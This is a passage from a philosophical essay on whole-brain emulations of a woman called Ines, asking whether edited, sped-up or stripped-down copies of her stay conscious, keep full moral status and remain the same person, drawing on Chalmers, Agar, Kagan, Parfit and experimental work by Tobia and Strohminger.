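The theory has serious problems. Nobody can calculate $\Phi$ for most systems, including a human brain. The theory also implies that a large but simple grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a person. Under the standard versions, a system isn't conscious if it is part of a larger, more integrated one, so adding a single bit nearby could end a mind's consciousness without affecting how it works. These problems don't refute the theory, but they make it a weak basis for confidently denying that Ines-0 has any experience.

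### When the copy isn't exact

Even if the replacement argument works, it covers only exact functional duplicates. That includes Ines-0, provided she copies everything that matters to how Ines's brain works. The argument doesn't quite cover Ines-1, because surgeons can't fit a circuit that runs at a hundred times the normal rate into a brain running at normal speed. Chalmers suggests slowing the whole system down for the test. This leaves open whether speed alone could change the quality of an experience, but he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do so when nothing else could.

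The argument is harder to apply when motives and abilities have been edited. Fading experience seems absurd in the argument only because everything else about the person stays the same. It isn't absurd for someone's experience to fade while her abilities also change, since this happens when we fall asleep. Extending the argument to Ines-2 and Ines-3 therefore requires another premise.

Perhaps small changes in organisation make only small changes in experience. This would fit Chalmers's claim that fundamental laws don't contain sudden jumps, and it might mean that Ines would still have experience after a slight increase in her liking for her work. But many small changes can add up to a total loss, so this principle can't guarantee that Ines-3 has any experience. Supporters of integrated information theory may not accept it even for Ines-2, because in systems small enough for anyone to calculate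 $\Phi$, a slight change in the connections often changes its value dramatically.

Another possibility is that any being that behaves in a sophisticated enough way is conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue for something like this about alien species. If thousands of species across the universe plan, talk and cooperate as we do, it would be suspicious for us alone to have experience. But Schwitzgebel makes an exception for mimics, and the company may have bred Ines-2 to seem happy. Ines-3 only translates, which is too narrow a skill to be much evidence of experience.

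A better premise is that an edited emulation is conscious if a living brain would still be conscious after the same edit. Suppose surgeons first changed the living Ines so that she loved her work and wanted to obey, then replaced her neurons with chips. If she was still conscious after the first operation, the replacement argument would imply that she stayed conscious through the second. She would then be organised just like Ines-2, so Ines-2 would be conscious too.

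Drugs and brain injuries give us some evidence about the first operation, because they often change what people want and enjoy without making them unconscious. Alexander's patients who take a high dose of an antidepressant may lose interest in sex, but they can still feel pain and see colours. It would be surprising if an unusual love of translation ended someone's experience. The premise therefore gives good support to the view that Ines-2 has experiences, as long as a living brain could be organised like hers, but it doesn't show whether she is as happy as she sounds.

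It gives less support to Ines-3, because whether a living brain stays conscious after a loss depends on what it loses. We would need a theory of consciousness to know which losses matter. According to global workspace theory, which Schwitzgebel considers probably the leading scientific account, a thought is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Translating a contract uses several of these together, so Ines-3 may well keep her workspace. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents that state. The company removed every thought unrelated to translation, which may have included all her thoughts about her own mind. She could therefore be conscious according to global workspace theory but not according to higher-order theories.

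Schwitzgebel warns that researchers have tested both theories mainly on humans and other vertebrates, so we can't safely apply them to very different machines. Ines-3 is an easier case than a machine designed from scratch, because her makers began with a human brain. But they may have deleted something that every person in the experiments had and nobody thought to test.

### What researchers expect

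Many researchers believe that some artificial systems could be conscious. Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, which Dreksler and colleagues published in 2025, and gives figures of 25 per cent for conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. In 2023 Chalmers estimated the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. The same year, a group of 19 researchers that included Schwitzgebel and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found no obvious technological barriers to conscious AI, judging by a range of mainstream theories of consciousness. Others, including Seth, Block and Godfrey-Smith, think conscious AI is very distant, if it is possible at all.

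The survey is only indirect evidence about emulations. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness, and people who expect conscious AI by 2100 may have very different machines in mind. Someone might expect conscious AI to be made of artificial living tissue and still agree with Searle that no program could feel anything. Someone else might doubt that designed systems will ever be conscious but make an exception for an exact copy of a human brain.

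## How much can be changed before moral status changes?

Suppose Ines-0 has the same experiences and moral status as Ines, and the company then starts to edit Ines-0. Whether an edit raises or lowers her status depends on which capacities it affects and on how status varies with those capacities. The same edit could matter a great deal on one account of moral status and not at all on another.

### Thresholds and scales

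On a threshold account, every being with enough of the right capacity has equal status, and having more of that capacity makes no difference. In the same way, a student who barely passes an exam has still passed, just like one with full marks. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, John Rawls based human equality on what he called a range property. Anyone whose sense of justice and ability to form a conception of a good life fall within a certain range has this property in full. Allen Buchanan also defends a threshold in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He thinks persons have their status because they can give reasons for what they do and respond to others' reasons, however well or badly they do it.

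On a scalar account, status rises with capacity. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) gives an example in which causing someone $h$ units of pain is wrong unless it produces at least $mh$ units of pleasure, where $m$ is proportional to the victim's status. If $m$ were 2 for a cat and 10 for Ines, hurting Ines would need five times as much justification as hurting the cat equally badly.

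A scale of moral status fits the common belief that an elephant counts for more than a lizard. But living people also differ in how well they reason, so a scale based on reasoning would rank Ines above a less able brother, which hardly anyone accepts. A threshold keeps the two equal, but two beings with almost the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of it and have very different statuses. The philosopher Jeff McMahan called the threshold "not so much a line as a chasm". Some philosophers combine a scale with a threshold. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) credits DeGrazia with the idea that status might rise steadily and level off where personhood begins.

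Ines-0 has all of Ines's capacities, so the two have equal status on any of these accounts. Ines-1 is well above a threshold for persons, with or without her extra speed. On a scale, she might rank slightly higher because she never tires, but speed alone gives her more thoughts in a day without making them better. Ines-2 reasons as well as before, so she is still above the threshold. She would rank lower on a scale only if it measured something like independence, which her wish to obey may have reduced. Ines-3 would rank much lower on most scales and might no longer count as a person.

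### Could an enhanced emulation rank above us?

Now suppose the company keeps improving Ines-1 until her reasoning is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a sheep's. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) calls a being with a higher moral status than ours a "post-person". He argues that post-persons are possible and that creating them would be wrong. Buchanan doubts they are possible, because he thinks improving the practical reasoning of someone who has already passed the threshold for personhood would only produce "an enhanced person".

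Agar replies that there may be more than one threshold for moral status. A language school, for example, puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Small differences in ability don't affect which class a student joins, but large ones do. Similarly, human differences in reasoning might all fall within one level of moral status, with room for another above it.

He also has to explain what further protection a post-person could have if sacrificing a person is already forbidden. He borrows an answer from McMahan, who thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a town. If that is right, our protection is very strong but limited, and another being's could be stronger.

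Buchanan's best objection is that nobody can describe the threshold for a moral status above that of persons. Agar says we should expect this. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can write out the main steps of the proof. Likewise, anyone who really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could do some of it, and would therefore be a post-person. He suggests that we ask what cleverer beings would probably conclude. He thinks there is probably a fourth level of status, because we already recognise three (those of rocks, sentient animals and persons) and practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit. He compares this to inferring life on other planets from life on ours, but considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases rather than one.

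Three cases are still very few, and they don't support Agar's conclusion. Sheep differ from rocks because they have experiences, and persons differ from sheep because they can reflect and reason. Each level came with a new kind of capacity, so the pattern gives us little reason to think that more reasoning would lead to a fourth level. If Agar replies that post-persons would have a new capacity we can't imagine, then the company could improve Ines-1's human abilities forever without producing a post-person.

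An enhanced emulation could be owed more than an ordinary person without having a higher status, because she has more at stake. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks it is more important to prevent a human's toothache than a mouse's, even if both hurt equally. Lloyd agrees, but only because the toothache also gets in the way of the person's work and friendships. When he imagines a person and a dog who each stub a toe and forget the pain at once, he doesn't find the person's pain more important. If Ines-1 runs at a hundred times normal speed, a fault that hurts her for one day by our clocks will give her a hundred days of pain, so the company should fix it urgently.

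Agar argues that we should avoid creating post-persons, if they are possible, even though he assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserve. Most people accept lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for serious human diseases, so post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us for similar reasons. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities" because the sacrifice brings a benefit, whereas in an emergency it prevents a disaster. Opportunities come up much more often than emergencies, and Agar holds that we have no duty to create beings with such needs.

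In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) replies that the comparison with monkeys is unfair, because people often mistreat monkeys and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. If people only ever treated monkeys as morality allows, monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without people. Douglas adds that even if ordinary people lost out overall, the richness of post-persons' lives might outweigh the loss. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add humans to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would suffer for it, but creating humans wouldn't obviously be wrong.

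Ingmar Persson also thought Agar was biased towards ordinary humans. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Agar answered that justice puts the worst off first, and that in a world with post-persons, ordinary humans would be the worst off. His worry is reasonable for emulations in particular, since a company that made one post-person could make a million copies of her within a week.

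*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* also considers a case where an ordinary human and an enhanced being are both about to die, we can rescue only one, and we can't tell whether the enhanced being has a higher status. The chapter recommends rescuing the enhanced being because its status is at least equal, so saving it can't be wrong, while saving the human might be. This argument fails if the enhanced being's status might be lower. *Weak transhumanism* cites J. Gray, who argued in 2020 that radical enhancement could reduce moral status, and we also can't be sure that an emulation like Ines-1 feels anything. The argument therefore can't justify rescuing an enhanced Ines-1 instead of Ines.

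### What Ines-3 has lost

Ines-3 resembles the stripped workers that Alexander feared. How much her losses matter depends on whether moral status comes from sentience or from personhood.

| What she has lost | If sentience gives status | If personhood gives status |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | She has one less source of discomfort | No effect |
| Love for anyone | She has lost much joy and grief, but can still feel other things | No effect, unless a person must be able to care about others |
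| Humour | She has one less pleasure | No effect |
| Thoughts about herself and her future | No effect on whether a feeling is good or bad now | She may no longer be a person |
| Thoughts about right and wrong | No effect | She can't answer for her conduct, so she may no longer be a person |

If sentience is enough for moral status, she keeps hers despite these losses, as long as her work can still please or frustrate her. On a version of this view in which status comes in degrees, she might count for less because her feelings are fewer or simpler, but she would have no status only if she could no longer feel.

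If full status requires personhood, we need to know which abilities make someone a person. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* lists several proposals for the ability full status depends on. Warren Quinn suggested the ability to will, Peter Singer the ability to plan for the future, McMahan self-awareness, and Agnieszka Jaworska the capacity to care. Ines-3 seems to will things, since she tries to get sentences right, and she may plan how to tackle a long document. She has no thoughts about herself. Whether she cares depends on whether caring about a translation counts.

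Buchanan's test is also hard to apply to her. If a client asks why she chose one word over another, she can explain, and she can change her mind when given a good reason, but she can't do this about anything outside her work. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Kagan thinks a being with any autonomy should have at least some rights, which get stronger as its autonomy increases. On this view, Ines-3 would have weak rights. Giving equal status to every being with any autonomy would protect her better. But it would also include a creature imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is lunch. Few people would regard that creature as their equal.

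### What she could have been

Another of Kagan's ideas might help Ines-3. His *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) argues that most people don't really think our species matters in itself. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* recounts an example from his lecture, that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan argues that most people value being a person, and also give some extra status to beings that could have been persons. He calls this view "modal personism" ("modal" refers to possibility), and isn't confident that anyone can defend it adequately.

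Lloyd illustrates the view with someone who suffers brain damage in a car accident. She would still be a person today if the accident hadn't happened, so she counts for more than an animal with the same abilities. The extra status depends on how close the possibility of being a person is. Lloyd's dog Fido would be a person only in a very different world, where dogs routinely had gene therapy to make them intelligent, so he gets very little extra status.

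If the company made Ines-3 by editing Ines-2 while she was running, the case is much like the car accident, and under modal personism it makes no difference that the company did it deliberately. But the company could also have edited a stored file and then run it for the first time, so that no person woke up and then lost her faculties. In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan argues that a person can survive into an impaired condition, but that someone who lacked the genes for a complex brain from the start could never have been a person. By similar reasoning, an Ines-3 who began as an edited file might never have had the chance to be a person, so a company could choose that method in order to owe her less.

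McMahan also argues that a being that can still become a person should count for at least as much as one that has lost the chance. That would help Ines-3 if the company kept a backup and could restore her missing faculties. But he points out that the same argument would help dogs if a gene sequence could make a dog's brain grow until the dog became a person. An operator might be able to edit an emulated dog in a similar way. Kagan could answer that Ines-3 is closer to being a person because she needs fewer changes, though each advance in editing would narrow the gap.

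It is also unclear why the mere possibility of having been a person should matter. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares this possibility to a missed kick in American football. Fans may regret a near miss more than a hopeless attempt, but the team scores nothing either way. He also describes two infants who lack the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, one because of an accident of development in the womb and the other because of a genetic condition. If nobody could have been born with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person, so modal personism gives that infant a higher status, which DeGrazia finds implausible.

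Suppose the company that designed Dora also designs a translator that is exactly like Ines-3 but was never a person. If the same badly written contract frustrates both of them equally, I can't see why Ines-3's frustration should matter more. The company may still have wronged Ines-2 by stripping her faculties, and may owe something for that, without Ines-3 having a higher moral status as a result.

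Modal personism would do even less for a version that had lost all feeling. In Lloyd's formula, a greater $m$ makes each unit of pain count for more, but if there is no pain, the result is zero whatever the value of $m$. Kagan might reply that beings can have interests without feeling anything, since he thinks it is bad for a plant to go without water. DeGrazia would disagree, because he thinks interests require feeling.

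### Human beings with severe cognitive impairments

Someone who denies that Ines-3 has moral status could mean that she has none, or that she has less than a person does. The first view is very hard to defend if she can feel frustration. Like her, some human beings with severe cognitive impairments never think about their future or their place in the world. If lacking such thoughts meant that nobody could wrong Ines-3, then nobody could wrong them, and torturing a dog wouldn't wrong the dog. A critic could avoid this by arguing that Ines-3 feels nothing, but that argument would depend on her lack of feeling, not her narrow mind.

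The view that she has less than full status is more plausible, but Lloyd presents a dilemma for it. If status depends on the abilities a being actually has, some severely impaired humans will have a status close to that of animals. Most people reject this. They think killing an impaired person for her organs, to save several other impaired people, is as wrong as doing the same to anyone else. If status depends on something else, such as what is typical of the being's species, it is hard to explain why that should matter.

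Lloyd tests the appeal to species with an imaginary case in which someone edits human genes so that humanity splits into two species that can't interbreed. By coincidence, every child in the next generation of one species is born with a severe cognitive impairment, while only a few in the other are. If moral status depended on what is typical of a species, the impaired children in the first would have a lower status than equally impaired children in the second, which can't be right. Lloyd proposes instead that all or almost all animals have the same moral status. If we extend this to sentient emulations, Ines-3 has the same status as Ines.

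However, Ines-3 is very different from most people with severe cognitive impairments. Many of them love their families and laugh at jokes but could never translate a contract, while she can translate but has lost those other abilities. A critic who agreed with Jaworska about caring, and thought it had to be caring about *others*, could give these people full status and deny it to Ines-3. The critic would still have to accept a lower status for any human who couldn't care about others, or find another reason to protect that human. The critic would also have to explain why caring about people gives someone full status but caring about translation doesn't.

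### One small edit at a time

The company could turn Ines-2 into Ines-3 gradually, by removing one joke or one fond memory at a time. Someone might argue that she therefore keeps her full status:

1. Ines-2 has full moral status.
2. If a version of her has full moral status, one small edit can't take it away.
3. A long series of small edits leads from Ines-2 to Ines-3.
4. So Ines-3 has full moral status.

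The same reasoning also works backwards. An empty program has no moral status, and adding one small piece to a program that has none can't give it any. Engineers could build Ines-2 by adding small pieces to an empty program, so by this argument she has no status. Together, the two arguments imply that Ines-2 has both full moral status and none. Similar reasoning would prove that hot coffee never gets cold, since losing a hundredth of a degree can't turn a hot cup into a cold one.

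Premise 2 seems true because it resembles the more modest claim that a small edit makes only a small difference. On a scalar account, the modest claim may well be true, but a thousand small losses add up to a big one. On a threshold account, either one edit takes her across the line or there is a stretch where it is unclear which side she is on, and in both cases she can still end up on the other side. Edits can also do more together than separately, as Minnick and colleagues found when they silenced cells in their simulated fly. And an edit that changes very little code might still remove something the rest of the mind depends on.

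Nobody could say exactly which edit stopped her from being a person. Buchanan accepts that his threshold has a fuzzy lower edge. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* compares such a threshold to the voting age. People disagree about whether it should be 16 or 21, but almost everyone agrees that 3 is too low and 30 too high. Likewise, Ines-2 with one joke missing is clearly still a person, and a program that retains only her spelling clearly isn't. Doubts about the versions in between don't make those two cases unclear. Ines-3 may well be one of these in-between versions, at least for personhood.

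*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* then rejects this defence of thresholds. One objection is that a blurred region must have edges, which would be just as arbitrary as a sharp line. That seems too hasty, because the edges could be blurred as well. Nobody can say where the doubtful heaps of sand begin, yet one grain is clearly not a heap. The more serious objection is that full moral status is too important to depend on an arbitrary choice, even though vagueness is harmless when a parent tells a child to come in when it gets dark.

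*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that we can't consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that every person is far superior to every animal. It proposes that we give up the second belief, which would make the threshold matter less. For example, if a capacity is measured from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, a dolphin might score 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10. Since nobody can justify putting the threshold at exactly 5, the child should count for only a little more than the dolphin. But if all persons are equal, the adult counts for no more than the child, and so should also count for only a little more than the dolphin.

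A small drop in moral status at the threshold would protect partly stripped emulations, because a version of Ines-2 just below it would have nearly as strong a status as one just above. If the drop were large, the company could gain a great deal by editing her until she was just below the threshold.

Another argument by small steps involves restricting an emulation without deleting any part of her. Suppose we accept that Ines-0 is conscious, because she talks about her experiences for the same reasons that Ines does. The company then limits how long she can think before each reply, lets her communicate only by typing, and restores her to the same saved state after every job. She is now rather like a prisoner who keeps reliving the same day. Such a prisoner would still be conscious, so the restricted Ines-0 should be too.

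This argument is more convincing than the one about deletions, because a prisoner keeps her whole mind. It works only if the company leaves Ines-0's mind alone. If the company saved computing time by simulating her neurons in less detail, she would no longer be like a prisoner with an intact brain.

Restrictions that each seem harmless can together leave serious doubt about whether Ines-3 is still conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that there were twenty, and that each had a 95 per cent chance of preserving her experience if the earlier ones had. The chance that she is still conscious would then be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. The company also deleted parts of her mind, so we should probably be less than 95 per cent confident about some of the changes made to her.

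## Is a modified emulation still the person it was copied from?

An edit could turn an emulation into somebody else without changing her moral status. A stranger, Mara, is a different person from Ines, but enslaving Mara would be just as wrong as enslaving Ines. If Ines-2 is a new person, the same may be true of her. Moral status can also change while identity stays the same. If an accident left the living Ines in a permanent coma, her family would still be visiting Ines, even though some philosophers would say her moral status had fallen.

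Whether an emulation is the same person as the original also matters to anyone deciding whether to be uploaded. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb imagines a well-dressed man who tells a dying patient that the death of the body need not be the end. Before paying him, the patient would want to know whether they would be the one who woke up. The answer also affects who owns Ines's flat after the scan, and whether a form she signed beforehand applies to Ines-2.

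### Three accounts of survival

On one account, a person survives through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The chains have to overlap because people forget. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid described a boy who was flogged for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy flag as a young officer, and later became a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If identity required direct memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. A chain of memories avoids this contradiction by linking the general to the boy through the officer.

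Ines-0 has all of Ines's memories and plans, so on this account she is Ines, provided that a scanner is an acceptable way to pass them on. The same goes for Ines-1, who runs faster and never tires but keeps those memories and plans. Ines-2 still remembers Ines's childhood, but her wish to obey didn't come from anything Ines had wanted or experienced. She is probably still Ines if all that matters is how much of Ines's psychology remains, but there is reason to doubt it if staying the same person requires character to change through one's own reasons and experiences.

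If the company strips Ines-3 in a single night, most of the links break at once and she is probably somebody new. But if it removes a few memories a day, each day's version keeps nearly everything the previous day's had, and the chain from Ines to Ines-3 stays intact. Ines would then survive just because the company destroyed her mind slowly, which is hard to believe.

Animalism, the view Olson defends, gives simpler answers. If Ines is a human animal, she can't become a program, and even a perfect copy of her mind would not be her. So none of the four versions is Ines, regardless of the edits. If the scan destroyed her brain, she died. If she survived the scan, she would still be Ines even after drugs and surgery that left her with a mind like Ines-3's.

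Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. As the LessWrong post *reasons for persons* summarises his view, once we know how well a woman remembers being a certain ten-year-old girl, and how similar their personalities are, we only have to decide how to use the words "same person". She should care about the psychological connection itself, which Parfit called Relation R. *reasons for persons* mostly agrees, but says Parfit owes us an explanation of why nearly everyone is so wrong, and so confident, about something so familiar.

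Parfit imagined a series of cases in which someone's memories are mixed with more and more of another person's. According to Wiley and Koene's *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016), he thought the question of who exists in the middle of the series was empty. He could say the same about versions between Ines-2 and Ines-3. His view works better for slow editing than a simple continuity account does, because few direct links to Ines remain at the end, however slowly the company made the changes.

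| Account | Ines-0 | Ines-1 | Ines-2 | Ines-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity: is she Ines? | Yes, if a scan can preserve continuity | Yes, on the same condition | Probably | Only if the changes were gradual |
| Animalism: is she Ines? | No | No | No | No |
| Parfit: how much of what matters is left? | All of it | Nearly all | Much of it | Little |

Wiley and Koene argue that if Ines would survive having surgeons replace her neurons with artificial ones one at a time, she would also survive having her brain destroyed in a scan and rebuilt artificially. Many people accept that she would survive the gradual replacement but think the scan would kill her and produce a mere copy. Wiley and Koene imagine an artificial neuron beside each of her own, and a switch that puts all the artificial ones in charge at once. A company that froze and scanned her brain at that moment could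 build exactly the same artificial brain, so the two procedures would differ only in where that brain ended up. Surgeons could also hand over control gradually, taking a minute, a month or ten years. The argument assumes that neither the location of the artificial brain nor the speed of the handover affects whether Ines survives.

A critic could answer that speed matters, because in a slow replacement each new part joins a mind that is already working. An animalist could accept the whole argument and conclude that Ines survives neither procedure. Ines-0 is also a program rather than an artificial brain, though Wiley and Koene think a simulation should be enough.

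### One scan, two copies

The company could start two copies of Ines-0, Left and Right, from the same file. Both remember Ines's life equally well, so there is no reason to say that only one of them is Ines. But they can't both be Ines, because then they would be one person, and Left can be in pain while Right isn't.

A believer in psychological continuity can say that it preserves identity only when it doesn't branch, so neither copy is Ines. On this view, whether Left is Ines depends on whether a technician in another building started Right. Some people conclude that no scan could ever preserve anyone, because someone could always have made a second copy. Wiley and Koene reply that surgeons could also carry out gradual replacement without destroying the original, so the mere possibility of a second copy doesn't count against scanning in particular.

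Parfit discussed a biological version of the problem, in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. On his view, Ines has the relation that matters to both Left and Right. Having two successors is therefore very different from having none, even if neither is strictly her.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute among supporters of uploading. Some think each branch, or copy, immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death. Others think identity consists mainly in memories, so making and deleting branches might sometimes be acceptable as long as the memories persist. On the first view, the employer of Hanson's plumber causes 999 deaths a day by keeping only one of the plumber's thousand copies. On the second, the plumber loses little except his memories of 999 short jobs.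 But a copy about to be deleted has nothing further to look forward to, and he may not be consoled that someone else remembers his childhood.

### Would the original survive uploading?

In a survey of professional philosophers in late 2020, about a thousand answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be death, and 27.5 per cent favoured survival. The rest were undecided or gave another answer. Respondents were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40 per cent favouring death and 35 per cent survival.

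Animalism probably doesn't explain most of the opposition to uploading, because only 19 per cent of respondents to the same survey favoured a biological view of personal identity, while 44 per cent favoured a psychological one. Some philosophers may doubt that an emulation would be conscious, which would explain why they prefer a teletransporter that rebuilds a living brain. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so these percentages may not represent the whole profession.

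People who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains for possible later revival, are much more optimistic. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked 46 of them whether the best possible emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, and 22 replied. Sixteen (73 per cent) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23 per cent) at least leaned towards no, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more hopeful about their field than other scientists are.

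We couldn't settle the matter by asking an emulation. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on. If Ines believed she would survive the scan, Ines-0 will sincerely say that she did, whether or not it is true.

### Which edits seem to make someone new?

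Psychologists have tested which changes people think threaten identity. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both when he had lost his memories of his life and when he had lost his desires, and highest, at 4.8, when he had lost his moral conscience.

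In another experiment, 209 people rated from 0 to 100 per cent how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, desires 40 and memories 39. Ratings for individual traits varied widely within each group. Losing the wish to be a doctor scored 36 per cent, for instance, while losing empathy for suffering scored 64 and losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.

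Giving Ines-2 a love of translating is most like changing her career ambitions, which people don't consider very important to identity. Her wish to obey could matter more. If she would now mistranslate a contract because a manager told her to, the company has changed her morals as well as her desires. Ines-3 has lost love, which is probably closer to losing empathy than to losing an ambition. Her loss of humour would matter less. When Strohminger and Nichols asked 118 people which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, participants chose honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it, and being funny in 23 per cent.

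Other researchers disagree about what drives these judgements. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss or altered agency did. A poster by Taylor, Kalbach and Rose reports three studies in which a person's purpose directly affected the judgements and morality did not. If people think of translating as Ines's purpose, they may see Ines-2 as more like her than ever.

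The direction of a change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. In 1848 an iron rod went through the brain of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, and people who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage". Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that they would have said something different if he had become kinder. He told 140 people about a man called Phineas whose accident turned him either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind, with the same size of change in both stories. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly agreeing that he was still the same person) to 7 (strongly agreeing that the original Phineas no longer existed). The average was 2.61 when he improved and 3.26 when he got worse, both on the "same person" side of the scale.

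The company might say the edit had finally helped Ines enjoy her work, while her sister might say it had made her servile. Tobia's result suggests that the sister would be more likely to conclude that Ines was gone, even if she and the company agreed about exactly what the edit had done. Tobia thinks philosophers have to decide whether the direction of a change matters to identity. If it doesn't, intuitions about cases like Gage's are poor evidence about identity. If it does, a theory based only on the amount of change is wrong.

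The participants may not have been thinking about identity in the philosophical sense. People can say that someone is "not the same person" after a year abroad without meaning that the person who left has ceased to exist. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's experiment with 301 people and found almost the same difference. They then asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and the two characters who argue about Phineas. Among the 268 people whose answers they analysed, 93 per cent of those who read about an improvement and 92 per cent of those who read about a deterioration said one.

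De Freitas and his co-authors (2018) argued that people think moral goodness defines a person, so that eliminating it eliminates the person. The head count makes it hard to take that literally. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone who says "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and also says that she visited her grandmother today. Ines's husband could likewise say that he lost his wife when the company edited her, and then talk to her. But Jim and Phineas each kept a living body throughout, and the participants may have been counting bodies, so their answers don't show that people would regard an emulation as the original.

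### Property, marriage and promises

Ines-2 and Mara both have a claim not to be tortured, so Ines-2's claim doesn't depend on whether she is Ines. Other claims depend on a particular person's past.

If Ines survives as Ines-0, she still owns her flat. If she died in the scanner, Ines-0 can inherit it only if Ines left it to her and the law allows emulations to inherit. Left and Right can't each own the whole flat, but they could share it. If Ines walked away from a harmless scan, the flat is still hers, even if Ines-0 remembers buying it.

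Marriage is harder to divide. Ines's husband promised to stay with one woman, and it isn't clear that he promised anything to a copy of her, let alone two copies. If he and Ines-0 want to stay married, they could avoid the problem by making new vows. But the change in Ines-2's character wouldn't by itself release him from his vows, because people's characters change during ordinary marriages too.

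In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and asks her to regard the man he would then be as a corrupted successor. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thought she might plausibly feel bound to the young man and believe that the older one could not release her.

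Tobia tested this story on another 140 people, together with a reversed version in which the young man wants to keep the land and later wants to give it away. Participants were more inclined to see the older man as the same person, free to release his wife from her promise, when he had become more generous (an average of 2.85, on the same scale as before) than when he had become more selfish (3.63). Tobia also notes that even people who call the older Russian a different person would still call the woman his wife, so he can remain her husband even if he can't release her from the promise.

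The company could be in a similar position to the Russian's wife if it promised Ines never to edit her motives, then edited them to make Ines-2, who cheerfully says she releases it from the promise. The company has still broken its word, whether or not Ines-2 is Ines. If she is somebody new, she can't cancel a promise made to Ines. If she is Ines, the company got her agreement by doing what it had promised not to do, and that agreement shouldn't excuse it.

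### Consent given before the scan

Ines might instead have signed a form that allowed the company to edit her motives later. Suppose Ines-1 is awake before the edit and objects to it. If she is Ines, she can withdraw her consent, as a patient can on the way to the operating theatre. If she is somebody new, Ines had no authority to agree on her behalf. So the company needs Ines-1's own consent, whichever theory of identity is true.

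The form matters more if the company edits a stored file, because then nobody is awake to object. It resembles an advance directive, in which a patient says what doctors should do if she can no longer decide for herself. If the person who wakes up is Ines, the form has some authority over what was done to her. If she is a new person, Ines was acting more like a parent choosing a child's character than like a patient. Parents may make many choices for a child, but are supposed to make them for the child's benefit, and Ines-2's wish to obey mainly benefits the company.

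The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's later work includes an objection to the view that an advance directive lapses when dementia changes a patient so much that she becomes a different person. The objection is that directives would then never apply, since they would lapse in the cases people write them for. Emulations raise a similar problem. If every change of motive created a new person, Ines could never consent to such a change on her own behalf, even one she badly wanted, such as losing a fear of flying.

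Public opinion may not be a reliable guide to when such forms are valid. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia reports an experiment suggesting that the direction of a change also affects ethical judgements about cases like these. People might accept or reject Ines's form depending on whether they liked the result. Jennifer Rowe, a commentator in the symposium, wondered whether people would be more likely to see the changed Gage as the same man if he embraced the change. Ines-2 does embrace hers, but the company made her that way, so her approval is weak evidence that Ines's consent was valid.

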